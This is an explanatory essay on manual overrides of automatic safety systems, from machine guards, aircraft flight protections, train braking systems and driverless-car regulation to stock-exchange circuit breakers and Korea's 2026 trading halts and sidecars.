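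In the later survey, 53.5% of respondents chose guards that are harder to defeat as an especially effective measure, and 41.5% chose guards that are easier to work with. But most respondents were safety professionals, not machine operators. In 2004, operators told inspectors they wanted changes including a better view and an additional operating mode. Neither survey measured what happened after a company tried either remedy, so the case for first removing the reason to defeat a guard rests mainly on machines like the mould maker's, where nothing else could have worked. KANBrief also recommends removing the reason first, then making defeat harder, then detecting it.

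Detecting a defeated guard can be fairly simple. If a worker changes a tool by hand and the switch never registers an open door, something is wrong. The control system can then alert a supervisor or keep the machine from starting. An alert achieves little where supervisors already tolerate defeated guards. Blocking the start is more effective, but if the task still has no safe mode, workers will have a reason to defeat the detection as well.

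## Manual override of automatic control in aircraft, trains and driverless cars

A pilot who overrides automatic control must immediately take over the automation's work while still flying, whereas a machinist can usually stop a milling machine and think about what to do next. The override therefore has to take effect quickly, and the pilot needs the skill to take over.

People can override automatic control in three main ways. They can disconnect it, as when a pilot presses a button to switch off the autopilot. They can overpower it by pushing or pulling harder than it does while it stays on. Or they can cut off its power or the data it depends on. The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 tried all three in 2014, and only cutting off the data fully worked.

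### A protection without an off switch

Airbus's flight computers protect against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. External vanes measure this angle. When the angle reaches a threshold, the computers lower the nose, and even a full pull on the control stick can't take it above a maximum. Both the threshold and the maximum fall as the aircraft flies faster.

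Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao on 5 November 2014. According to BFU (2015), Germany's air accident investigation bureau, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack vanes froze during the climb, and the computers kept receiving an angle of about 4.5 degrees. Near 31,000 feet, the co-pilot noticed an odd speed indication and disconnected the autopilot. The threshold for the angle-of-attack protection had by then fallen to 4.2 degrees. With the autopilot on, the protection would have activated only at a full degree above the threshold, so disconnecting the autopilot triggered it immediately.

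The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, although the co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three quarters of the way back. After about 45 seconds the commander took over, pulled it all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. The commander then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

Overpowering the protection might not have worked at a higher speed. A full pull commands the maximum angle, which was 5.8 degrees when the descent began but falls as speed increases. If it had fallen below the false reading of 4.5 degrees, the nose would have kept dropping despite a full pull. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) reports that EASA, the European regulator, warned of such a worst case a month later.

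The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. They reset two computers, which changed nothing, and exchanged messages with technicians on the ground. The flight computers compare the three vanes and reject any that disagrees with the others. Here they had rejected the third vane, the only one still working. The technicians first suggested switching off the unit processing that vane's data, which didn't help either. Later the technicians worked out from the readings that the other two vanes were probably frozen.

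At 08:59, 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off one of the two units supplying false data. The computers then had only one accepted source left and changed to a simpler mode without the stall protection. The controls behaved normally again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

The stall protection had no switch of its own, so the crew disabled it with the switches for the air-data units. Airbus made this an official procedure in December, telling crews to keep one unit on and turn two off. EASA (2014) made it mandatory from 11 December. However, a crew that uses the procedure also loses protection against a real stall.

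### Who should have the last word

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed such a limit. Airbus uses hard limits, so in normal operation the computers block any command that would exceed them. Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, such as the 777, have soft limits. The controls get heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

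The argument for hard limits is that pilots in an emergency have no time to judge exactly how hard to pull. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will keep the wing just short of a stall. The limits also protect crews who haven't noticed a problem. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection*, a report by the French air accident investigator BEA, describes an Air France A321 approaching Paris in July 2012. The crew did not notice their speed falling until the protection acted, and the flight ended without injuries or damage.

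The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. Overstressing the airframe may be better than hitting something, and only the pilot can see which danger is greater. The controls still get heavier near the limit, which warns a pilot who is approaching it by mistake. But a frightened pilot may push through the resistance when staying within the limit would be safer.

Both kinds of limit depend on sensors. In November 2008, an A320 on a check flight near Perpignan stalled and fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew didn't know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack vanes, and they lost control while checking how the aircraft behaved at low speed. A frozen vane can therefore leave a protection inactive during a real stall, as well as trigger it when there is no stall.

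Whether to use hard limits depends on how often pilots wrongly exceed a limit compared with how often a limit wrongly stops them. The BFU collected data from airlines on how often sensor vanes had stuck, but the airlines used different methods and the BFU's interim report gives no rate. Hard limits seem defensible if crews also have a quick, practised way to disable them when the sensors fail. The Lufthansa crew had to work out how to disable them with help from the ground, and were fortunate to have enough height.

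### A trim wheel that would not turn

The authority to override an automatic system is of little use to a pilot who can't physically do it. MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On 10 March 2019, a single faulty sensor activated it repeatedly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, 2023).

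Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* summarises the procedure Boeing gave crews after an earlier MAX crash in Indonesia. Pilots were to counter the nose-down movement with the electric trim switches, which tilt the stabilizer the other way. If necessary, they were then to cut power to the trim motor and move the stabilizer by hand with a wheel.

About two and a half minutes after take-off, the first officer called twice for the cut-out and the captain agreed, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*. The cut-out stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer was already tilted too far nose-down. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describes a cockpit recording in which both pilots strain at the wheel and remark that it isn't working.

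The wheel was hard to turn partly because the pilots were pulling back the control column to keep the nose up. This moved the elevator, the hinged surface behind the stabilizer, and increased the force against the movement they needed. The aircraft was also flying very fast because the engines stayed near take-off power. Clifford Law Offices, a US law firm that represents accident victims, puts the speed during the MCAS activations at 250 to 340 knots. The force of the air grows with the square of speed, so other things being equal it was about 85% greater at 340 knots than at 250.

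The encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* notes that, unlike on earlier 737s, both cut-out switches disabled all electrical control of the stabilizer, so the crew could not stop MCAS without also losing electric trim. Near the end of the flight, electric trim commands reappeared in the flight data, presumably because the pilots had restored power to raise the nose. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

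Ethiopian investigators blamed the crash on MCAS. French and US investigators objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that using the electric trim properly before the cut-out would have kept the control forces manageable afterwards (AIN, 2022). That may well be true, but the override was fragile because it depended on the crew completing another step first, within minutes of take-off, in an emergency, while the automation kept undoing their work.

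### A valve on a steam locomotive

At Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire, an override worked as designed, but the crew should not have used it. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the incident, which involved a charter train on 7 March 2015. The train's steam locomotive, Tangmere, dated from 1947 but had two modern protection systems. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn before a caution or stop signal and some speed restrictions, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button within 2.7 seconds. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast or passes it.

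Opening a valve near the cab floor stopped both systems from applying the brakes. Crews needed to do this when AWS was faulty or another locomotive was towing Tangmere. The warnings and displays could still appear to work normally with the valve open, so the crew had little to remind them that the systems could not apply the brakes.

The driver was leaning out of the window because steam obscured the windscreen, and took 4.1 seconds to acknowledge a warning for a speed restriction. The brakes came on. The rules required the driver to stop and call the signaller, but the driver instead indicated the problem to the fireman, who opened the valve. The brakes released within about 12 seconds. During that time the horn sounded again, for a caution signal. The driver acknowledged it, thinking it was part of the first warning, and never saw the signal.

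The next signal was red. TPWS detected that the train was going too fast, but the open valve prevented the system from applying the brakes. The driver braked too late and stopped 550 metres past the signal, across a junction that another train had cleared less than a minute before. Nobody was hurt. RAIB calculated that with TPWS working, the train would still have overrun the signal by about 420 metres but stopped clear of the other train's path.

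The crew wanted to avoid a delay, since a steam train takes time to get moving again. They also didn't fully understand that the valve disabled TPWS as well as AWS. The driver knew the rule, having correctly answered questions about AWS brake applications in an earlier test.

Several safeguards on the valve had failed. It was supposed to have a seal that would show if someone had opened it, but the driver had never seen one in place. The data recorder's channel for the valve had not worked since at least April 2014. A design standard required the valve to be out of reach of the driving position, but this did not stop a fireman from opening it.

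Recorder data existed for only three earlier days of main-line running, and crews had used the valve to bypass the brakes on two of them. The sample is small, and RAIB didn't know why the company had downloaded those particular days. Together with witnesses' accounts, the data led RAIB to conclude that bypassing had almost certainly become accepted among some of Tangmere's crews.

The warning horn gave crews a reason to bypass the brakes. It produced 90 to 95 decibels in a cab where the noise could reach 91, so drivers missed warnings and the brakes came on. A louder horn would have prevented much of this braking, much as a safe set-up mode removes the reason to defeat a machine guard. The company had moved the horn closer to the driver in 2013, but the unwanted braking continued. In October 2015, another of its firemen bypassed a TPWS brake application near Doncaster to save time. The regulator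 banned the company from the main line in February 2016 and lifted the ban in late March, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB demands West Coast Railway safety review after Wootton Bassett SPAD* (2016).

### How much time a takeover leaves

At 59 mph, Tangmere travelled 71 metres in the 2.7 seconds allowed for the driver's response and 108 metres in the 4.1 seconds the driver took. The extra 37 metres made little difference to the train's ability to stop. The main problem was that the driver didn't know there was a reason to brake. The caution signal stood about 2,000 metres before the red one and the train needed about 770 metres to stop, so the driver had roughly 50 seconds after the caution signal to start braking.

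Drivers of cars have much less time. If an obstacle is D metres ahead, a car travels at v metres a second and its brakes slow it by a metres per second squared, the time left before someone must start braking is

t = D / v − v / 2a

The table applies this to a partly automated car whose lane is closed 200 metres ahead. It assumes hard braking at 6 metres per second squared and no room to steer round the closure.

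| Speed | Distance covered each second | Braking distance | Time left to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 13.4 m | 15 m | 13.8 s |
| 45 mph | 20.1 m | 34 m | 8.3 s |
| 60 mph | 26.8 m | 60 m | 5.2 s |
| 75 mph | 33.5 m | 94 m | 3.2 s |

Doubling the speed from 30 to 60 mph cuts the time a driver has to take over and start braking by more than half, because the car reaches the closure sooner and needs more room to stop. A driver who takes six seconds to respond at 60 mph starts braking 0.8 seconds too late and reaches the closure at about 35 mph.

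### Why automation erodes the skill to replace it

People who take over from automatic control need time to understand the situation as well as time to react. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observes that operators who ran industrial processes by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and must act on minimal information.

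Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that automation makes taking over manually harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whose physical skills deteriorate from lack of practice. An operator who has lost these skills may overcorrect when moving a process to a new level, making it swing back and forth instead of changing smoothly. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet they usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

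Operators can't reliably catch failures just by watching the automation. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to abnormal conditions, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators also can't check each decision of a computer that works faster and uses more factors than they can. And automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

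Her remedies include a period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to particular failures. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely intervene. For failures that develop within seconds, she thinks designers need a reliable automatic response. If they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the process.

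Bainbridge's paper argues mainly from earlier studies and industrial examples, but more recent aviation cases support parts of it. The Air France crew in 2012 did not notice that their speed was falling, which fits Bainbridge's account of monitoring. The Lufthansa commander had 12,414 hours on that type of aircraft and could still level off by hand, but finding the cause took 55 minutes and help from the ground. That is better evidence of a lack of knowledge than of lost flying skill, and more hand-flying would probably not have helped. None of these cases shows that pilots' manual skill has declined. To show that, researchers would have to compare pilots who often fly by hand with similar pilots who rarely do.

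### Overrides held by people outside the car

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so an override has to work for someone outside the car. California's rules on this took effect on 1 July 2026 under AB 1777. According to the text on FindLaw, manufacturers must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, through both a dedicated telephone line and a voice link in the car. The remote operator who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.

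Officials can also send a "geofencing" message ordering cars to leave or avoid an area, and the manufacturer must pass it to its fleet within two minutes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate the order, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each message must include a duration, which officials can extend if necessary.

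These limits are too long to prevent an imminent collision. A car at 30 mph travels about 400 metres in 30 seconds and a mile in two minutes. The limits also apply only to answering the call and issuing the direction, so they don't guarantee when a car will stop or leave. The rules are more useful for moving a car that is blocking a fire engine or keeping other cars away from a fire.

These rules give the official the authority, but because the manufacturer has most of the equipment, the official may have no way to move the car if the manufacturer's network fails. Some cars have an override that a person can operate on the spot, and for those cars the law requires manufacturers to give police and firefighters access to it and training. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a bill that would require a manual override in every commercial driverless vehicle.

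The DMV has a slower but broader override, because it can restrict where a company's cars may drive. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Similar incidents had occurred in May and recurred despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. The new restriction lasts until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

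Emergency geofencing probably would not have covered the construction closure, because the law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event and crews usually plan roadworks in advance. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's order also followed a separate incident in which a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. This override is old and simple, but it works only if the human or automated driver recognises it and complies.

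*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo extended the pause to all five areas where it offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars continued to use ordinary streets. Testing with trained specialists on board would also continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). At 60 mph, a specialist who first sees a closed lane 200 metres ahead has about five seconds to take over. If the car hasn't recognised the closure, it may not warn the specialist.

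## Trading halts in financial markets

A stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. It doesn't depend on an official noticing a problem and deciding to act, as California's DMV did when it barred Waymo from the freeways. Because everyone in the market knows the threshold in advance, investors may sell faster if they expect a halt. Other stopping overrides mostly avoid this problem, since a milling machine, for example, doesn't speed up because someone is about to press its stop button.

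Exchanges normally match buyers and sellers continuously, whenever their prices meet. The United States introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988 on the advice of the Brady Commission, a presidential task force that studied the "Black Monday" crash of October 1987. By 2016, more than 30 countries had some form of trading halt or price limit, according to an industry guide cited in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017).

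### Why an exchange stops trading

*Critical Market Crashes* explains that a trading halt gives brokers time to reach clients, take new instructions and collect margin, the money that investors who trade on credit must deposit against losses. When prices fall quickly, a broker who can't reach a client may have to sell the client's shares, which pushes prices down further.

A halt may also prevent a run. Suppose a large bank defaults and investors don't yet know who will lose money. Those who turn out to be badly affected will have to sell. The others would prefer to wait, but if they expect a rush of sales, they may sell first to get a better price. During a halt, investors can find out how badly they are affected, and some will no longer need to sell.

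Halting trading also has drawbacks. An investor who needs cash during a halt can't sell shares to get it, so a halted market is not a safe state for everyone. A halt also interrupts price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what people know. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still had some of the largest cumulative losses. This is weak evidence against halts, because it covers only three countries and their markets may have fallen for other reasons.

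### The thresholds

US rules for halting trading compare the S&P 500 share index with its previous close. Korea does the same with its main index, the KOSPI, and its smaller one, the KOSDAQ, but the index must stay beyond the threshold for a minute before trading halts. China's rule lasted four days in January 2016.

| Market | First halt | Second halt | Closed for the day | Length of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
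| United States | 7% fall | 13% fall | 20% fall | 15 minutes |
| Korea | 8% fall | 15% fall | 20% fall | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| China (2016) | 5% fall | None | 7% fall | 15 minutes |

The two shorter US halts apply only to falls between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. For sharp moves in individual shares, the US uses a separate rule called Limit Up-Limit Down (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). It keeps a stock's trades within a price band around its recent average price. A mistaken order can halve one company's share price while barely moving the index, so it would not trigger a market-wide halt.

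Korea has a milder measure called a sidecar, which suspends only program trading, where computers place orders for many shares at once. Traders often use these orders to profit from price gaps between shares and index futures, which are contracts to trade the index at a set price on a later date. If futures suddenly become cheap relative to shares, programs buy the futures and sell the shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market. A sidecar is meant to interrupt this link between the two markets.

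For the KOSPI, a sidecar starts when futures on its 200 leading shares have stayed at least 5% above or below the previous close for one minute. The exchange then suspends program orders in the direction of the move for five minutes, while ordinary investors can still trade and the futures market stays open. On the KOSDAQ, the futures must move 6% and the share index 3% in the same direction. Sidecars apply to rises as well as falls, unlike Korea's full halts.

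### A halt and a reopening

The KOSPI's halt on 6 November 2026 followed a steep overnight fall in US technology shares. The index opened at 5,263, 2.2% below its previous close, and the exchange stopped trading 3 minutes and 33 seconds later, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (2026). Under the one-minute rule, the index must have crossed the 8% threshold by about 9:02:30, after falling nearly six more percentage points in two and a half minutes.

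For the next 20 minutes, investors could cancel orders but not place new ones, according to the rules described in 성 (2026), *美 CPI 쇼크에 '휘청'⋯코스피·코스닥 나란히 '서킷 브레이커'*. The exchange then collected orders for ten minutes to match them at a single price. This kind of auction lets buyers gather before anyone trades, so the first large sell order doesn't set the price alone.

By this timetable, continuous trading resumed at about 9:33:30. Prices kept falling, and 김 (2026) reports in *코스피, 서킷브레이커 이어 매도 사이드카 발동* that the exchange imposed a sidecar on program selling at about 9:34. The sidecar came after the trading halt, although it is the milder measure and has a lower threshold. The index was down 8.78% at its lowest point that day, well short of the 15% needed for a second halt, and closed down 6.02%.

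### How a halt could bring itself about

The magnet effect is the hypothesis that prices move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. Chen and colleagues summarise an early version of the argument from Subrahmanyam (1994). Some investors have to trade on a given day whatever the price, for example to pay a debt. If they think the market may close before they are ready, they bring their orders forward. Fewer people may be willing to trade with them then, so the same orders move the price more.

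Chen and colleagues show that a halt can have a similar effect even in a market where everyone can trade easily and nobody has private information. Their model has one stock, which pays a single dividend at the end of the day, and a riskless bond. News about the dividend, D, arrives continuously:

dD = μD dt + σD dZ

Here μ is the expected growth rate, σ measures how much the news varies, and dZ is a small random shock.

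One group of investors knows the true growth rate μ. The other believes the rate is μ + δ, where δ rises after good news, falls after bad news and tends to drift back to an average. After a run of bad news, the second group is usually more pessimistic than the first. Each group knows the other's views but still disagrees.

Both groups want to maximise the expected logarithm of their final wealth. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so these investors won't accept any chance of ruin, whatever the possible gain. The optimists still borrow to buy more stock while the market is open, because they can sell gradually if the price falls and keep their debts covered.

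A circuit breaker takes away that protection. In the model, the market closes once the price falls to (1 − α) times its opening level, where α might be 7%, and stays closed until the dividend arrives. An optimist who still has debts then can't sell as the news gets worse and may be unable to repay. Optimists therefore have to clear their debts by the time the market closes, which they can do only by selling stock to the pessimists at a price that matches the pessimists' gloomier view.

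Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth. If pessimists hold a share w of all wealth and value the stock at V₁, and optimists value it at V₂, the model's price P satisfies

1/P = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

At closure, P equals V₁ no matter how little the pessimists own. The table uses invented valuations of $90 for the pessimists and $100 for the optimists.

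| Pessimists' share of wealth | Price without a circuit breaker | Price at closure | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $98.90 | $90 | 9% |
| 30% | $96.77 | $90 | 7% |
| 50% | $94.74 | $90 | 5% |

The extra fall is largest when pessimists own little, which Chen and colleagues call surprising. Optimists then normally set the price almost alone, so the price has further to fall when they have to stop borrowing.

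Part of the drop comes before the price reaches the threshold, because optimists anticipate the closure and start selling early. Near the threshold, each piece of bad news both lowers the expected dividend and makes a closure more likely, so the price reacts more strongly than it would without a circuit breaker. The price therefore reaches the threshold after milder news. This effect is negligible far from the threshold and generally grows as the price approaches it, except very close to it, where the price would almost certainly have reached it anyway.

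Regulators who choose a threshold by counting the past days on which the index fell 5% will underestimate how often a 5% circuit breaker would act, because there was no circuit breaker to speed up falls in that period. They may then set the threshold too tight.

The model also predicts a benefit. A circuit breaker cuts off the worst falls, so very wide daily price ranges become rarer and the typical day's range can narrow. However, prices move more within that range, and moderately wide ranges become more common.

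The 2017 draft concluded that a circuit breaker makes investors worse off by stopping them from sharing risk. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), found that welfare can fall or rise depending on why people trade. If one group borrows to hold more stock because it can bear losses better than the other, both groups gain from the trade, and a halt that discourages it does harm. If the group borrows because it is wrongly optimistic, a rule that makes it borrow less may limit the losses from its mistake.

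The model assumes that the market stays shut until the dividend is paid, which probably exaggerates the effect of a short halt. An investor with debts has much less to fear from 15 minutes without trading than from a whole afternoon. The model fits best where a first halt is likely to lead quickly to a closure for the day, as it did in China.

### Four days in China

China's regulator introduced its circuit breaker after the extreme price movements of 2015. On the first trading day, 4 January 2016, the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues report that the fall reached 7% only seven minutes after trading resumed, which closed the market for the day.

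The next two days passed without a halt. On 7 January the index reached the 5% threshold at 9:42, twelve minutes after the market opened. Trading resumed at 9:57 and ended for the day about three minutes later, so investors had roughly 15 minutes to trade. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

Ordinary fluctuation can hardly explain these falls. If the index's daily movement had a standard deviation of 2%, spread evenly over the four-hour Chinese trading day, a typical seven-minute move would be about 0.34%. The fall from 5% to 7% was nearly six times that. Even if the day was three times as turbulent as usual, the fall was about twice the typical move.

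The speed fits the magnet effect well. Investors who saw trading resume after a 5% fall knew that another two points would stop them from selling until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do it at once. But frightened investors might have sold just as fast without a threshold. We can't separate the two explanations without knowing how the index would have moved without the rule, and two days of trading can't show that. Those days are still good evidence that the thresholds were too close together.

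Hui Chen, who helped develop the model at MIT's Sloan business school, told the school that the Chinese rule was clearly unsuccessful and asked whether a different design could have prevented the failure. The US and Korean rules leave six or seven percentage points between the first and second halts, and the market must fall further before it closes for the day. When trading resumes after a US halt at 7%, the market is still 13 points from a full-day closure, so investors have less reason to rush.

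### Five days in the United States

Before 2020, the US circuit breaker had halted trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. Its thresholds were then set in points of the Dow Jones index. The index took five hours to fall 350 points, about 4.5%, which triggered a half-hour halt at 2:36 p.m. After trading resumed, it fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market early.

As in China, the second fall was much faster than the first and the thresholds were close together, with the one that closed the market at about 7%. The market stabilised the next day, and regulators replaced the point-based thresholds with wider ones based on percentages.

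The wider thresholds first halted trading during the Covid-19 pandemic. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* lists four halts at the 7% level, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Each time, the market reopened without reaching the 13% threshold. In China and in 1997, the second threshold was only two or three percentage points below the first, rather than six, so the lack of a second halt in 2020 doesn't by itself show that the US market was calmer.

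A later analysis, published by the exchanges' international trade association, used high-frequency records of trades and quoted prices around the four halts. Traders tended to avoid trading aggressively just before a halt, which is the opposite of what Subrahmanyam's argument predicts. After trading resumed, returns on average stabilised, trading costs fell, and selling pressure eased more than after halts in single stocks. The association's members operate these halts and benefit from a favourable verdict, so the result needs support from independent researchers.

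*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is also favourable overall, but less so about the minutes after reopening. It found that the halts raised volatility and the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, immediately after trading resumed. They also increased trading, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. These results may be compatible with the lower trading costs in the other analysis, because average costs over a longer period could be lower even if costs rose at first. The study also found that exchanges reopened at noticeably different times, which may have made it harder to find the best price.

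The study used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. This method is hard to apply to a market-wide halt because the halt affects every US stock at once. Any comparison group has to come from other days or other markets, which may not have had the same panic.

An empirical analysis in the 2024 version of Chen and colleagues' model supports the model's predictions that volatility and trading activity rise sharply as the market approaches the threshold, and that large falls become more likely relative to large rises. These predictions can be consistent with the finding that traders held back, because total trading can increase even while fewer people place orders that accept any available price. A price can also reach the threshold sooner without anyone rushing to sell, because each trade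 moves it further. The trade association's result is therefore stronger evidence against Subrahmanyam's version of the magnet effect than against the later one.

In a review of circuit breakers, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes the theoretical results as mixed, but thinks most of them count against any halt compared with free trading. It says research relies on theory because halts are so rare. Circuit breakers have halted US trading on five days in more than three decades, and four of those days fell within a ten-day span of the same crisis in 2020, so generalisations from them rest largely on one event. Korea has since had many more halts.

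### Korea's halts in 2026

Korea introduced its circuit breaker in December 1998, and it halted the KOSPI six times in the next 27 years. It halted the index nine more times between the start of 2026 and 29 July, according to exchange figures reported by 문 (2026) in *“4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카*.

Press reports disagree about the total since then. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), a Yonhap news agency story, counts the halt of 6 November as the year's tenth, while 김 counts it as the eleventh. The difference goes back to July. NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026) reports the exchange's announcement of a halt on 28 July and counts it as the year's eighth. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), also from Yonhap, counts another halt the next day as the eighth too. The English reports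 thus seem to have missed one of the two halts. Eleven is the better figure because it matches the exchange's count of nine by 29 July plus one halt in October and one in November.

The last four of these halts had different outcomes.

| Date | Trading stopped | Fall when trading stopped | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 10:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| 29 July | 12:32 p.m. | Just over 8% | 6.0% |
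| 15 October | 12:38 p.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | Just over 8% | 6.0% |

On three of the four days, the index closed higher than it had been when trading stopped, and it did not reach the second threshold on any of them. On 28 July, the halt did not stop the fall. These results were better than China's, but they don't prove that the halts helped, because a share index that has just dropped 8% in a few hours sometimes rebounds anyway.

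Korea's two markets also halt separately, so a halt in one may shift selling to the other. The US avoids this by stopping all its exchanges together. On 29 July the exchange stopped the KOSDAQ about 13 minutes before the KOSPI, and on 15 October about 15 minutes before. Both times the KOSPI reached its threshold while the KOSDAQ was still closed. Investors who needed cash and couldn't sell KOSDAQ shares may have sold KOSPI shares instead. But the same bad news was hitting both markets, so the KOSPI might have reached its threshold anyway.

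Eleven halts give researchers a better chance to test the magnet effect. Korea's full halts apply only to falls, so a researcher could compare how fast the index moves from 7% to 8% in each direction. Prices often fall faster than they rise even without a threshold, so the researcher would also have to compare moves further from the threshold, such as from 5% to 6%. If falls speed up near 8% and rises do not, the threshold is a likely cause. The sidecar complicates the test because it acts in both directions at around 5%.

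### The argument over sidecars

Sidecars have become far more common than full halts. According to *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026), the exchange used 49 on the KOSPI in 2026 by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. There were three in 2025. In July 2026, the KOSPI had a sidecar on 14 of the first 20 trading days. At least four more followed between 15 October and 6 November.

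Totals for the two markets combined are less reliable. Im's figures add up to 81 sidecars by 23 September, while *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다* (서, 2026) gives a total of 77 on 7 September, and both totals are records. Later sidecars don't explain the difference, because Im reports none on either market since the start of that month.

A fixed threshold makes such a jump likely in a volatile year, because volatility need not rise much for a rare measure to become frequent. Suppose that daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. A move of 5% or more in either direction would happen on about three of 250 trading days. If the standard deviation rises to 3%, it would happen on about 24. These figures are only a guide, since real prices have more extreme days than a bell curve and a sidecar can also start on a day when the market later recovers.

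서, a professor of business at Sangmyung University, argues that investors will treat sidecars as noise if they happen every other day. That would weaken their value as warnings, much as repeated false alarms do. But sidecars would still block program orders even if investors ignored the warning.

Other critics doubt that the block is useful. Lee reports their argument that orders build up during the five minutes and flood in afterwards, and that investors may rush to trade before the threshold is reached, which would be a magnet effect. Critics also point to 28 and 29 July, when the market kept falling after a sidecar until it reached a full halt. Im adds that the rules, which date from 2001, can't distinguish a serious disruption from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade.

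The July examples are weaker evidence than they seem. By 29 July the KOSPI had triggered 23 sidecars for falling prices but only nine full halts, so most falls that set off a sidecar never reached 8%. Critics who look only at days with a full halt miss the sidecars that weren't followed by one. Those sidecars don't prove that the mechanism works, though, since most 5% falls would probably have stopped before 8% anyway. A fairer test would compare volatility in the hour after falls that just reached the sidecar threshold with volatility after falls that just missed it.

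The other 20 sidecars triggered by that date blocked program buying when prices were rising. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics quoted by Lee, complains that nobody objected while the market was rising abnormally, and he regards the fall as an inevitable correction. If he is right, the falls aren't evidence that the sidecar failed, because it can slow a correction but can't remove its cause.

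The US introduced a sidecar in 1988 and scrapped it in 1999, after its securities regulator found that halts could undermine price discovery. After a sharp move in a major stock, Hong Kong instead lets trading continue within a price band for five minutes. Unlike a complete halt, this allows some price discovery and lets buyers respond, but a seller who needs to trade below the band still has to wait.

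Korea could also set the threshold according to recent volatility, so that sidecars would be unusual again. But the exchange would then allow larger moves when investors are most nervous. This would matter only if sidecars reduce volatility, and the exchange could help settle that question by publishing detailed data on orders before, during and after each one.

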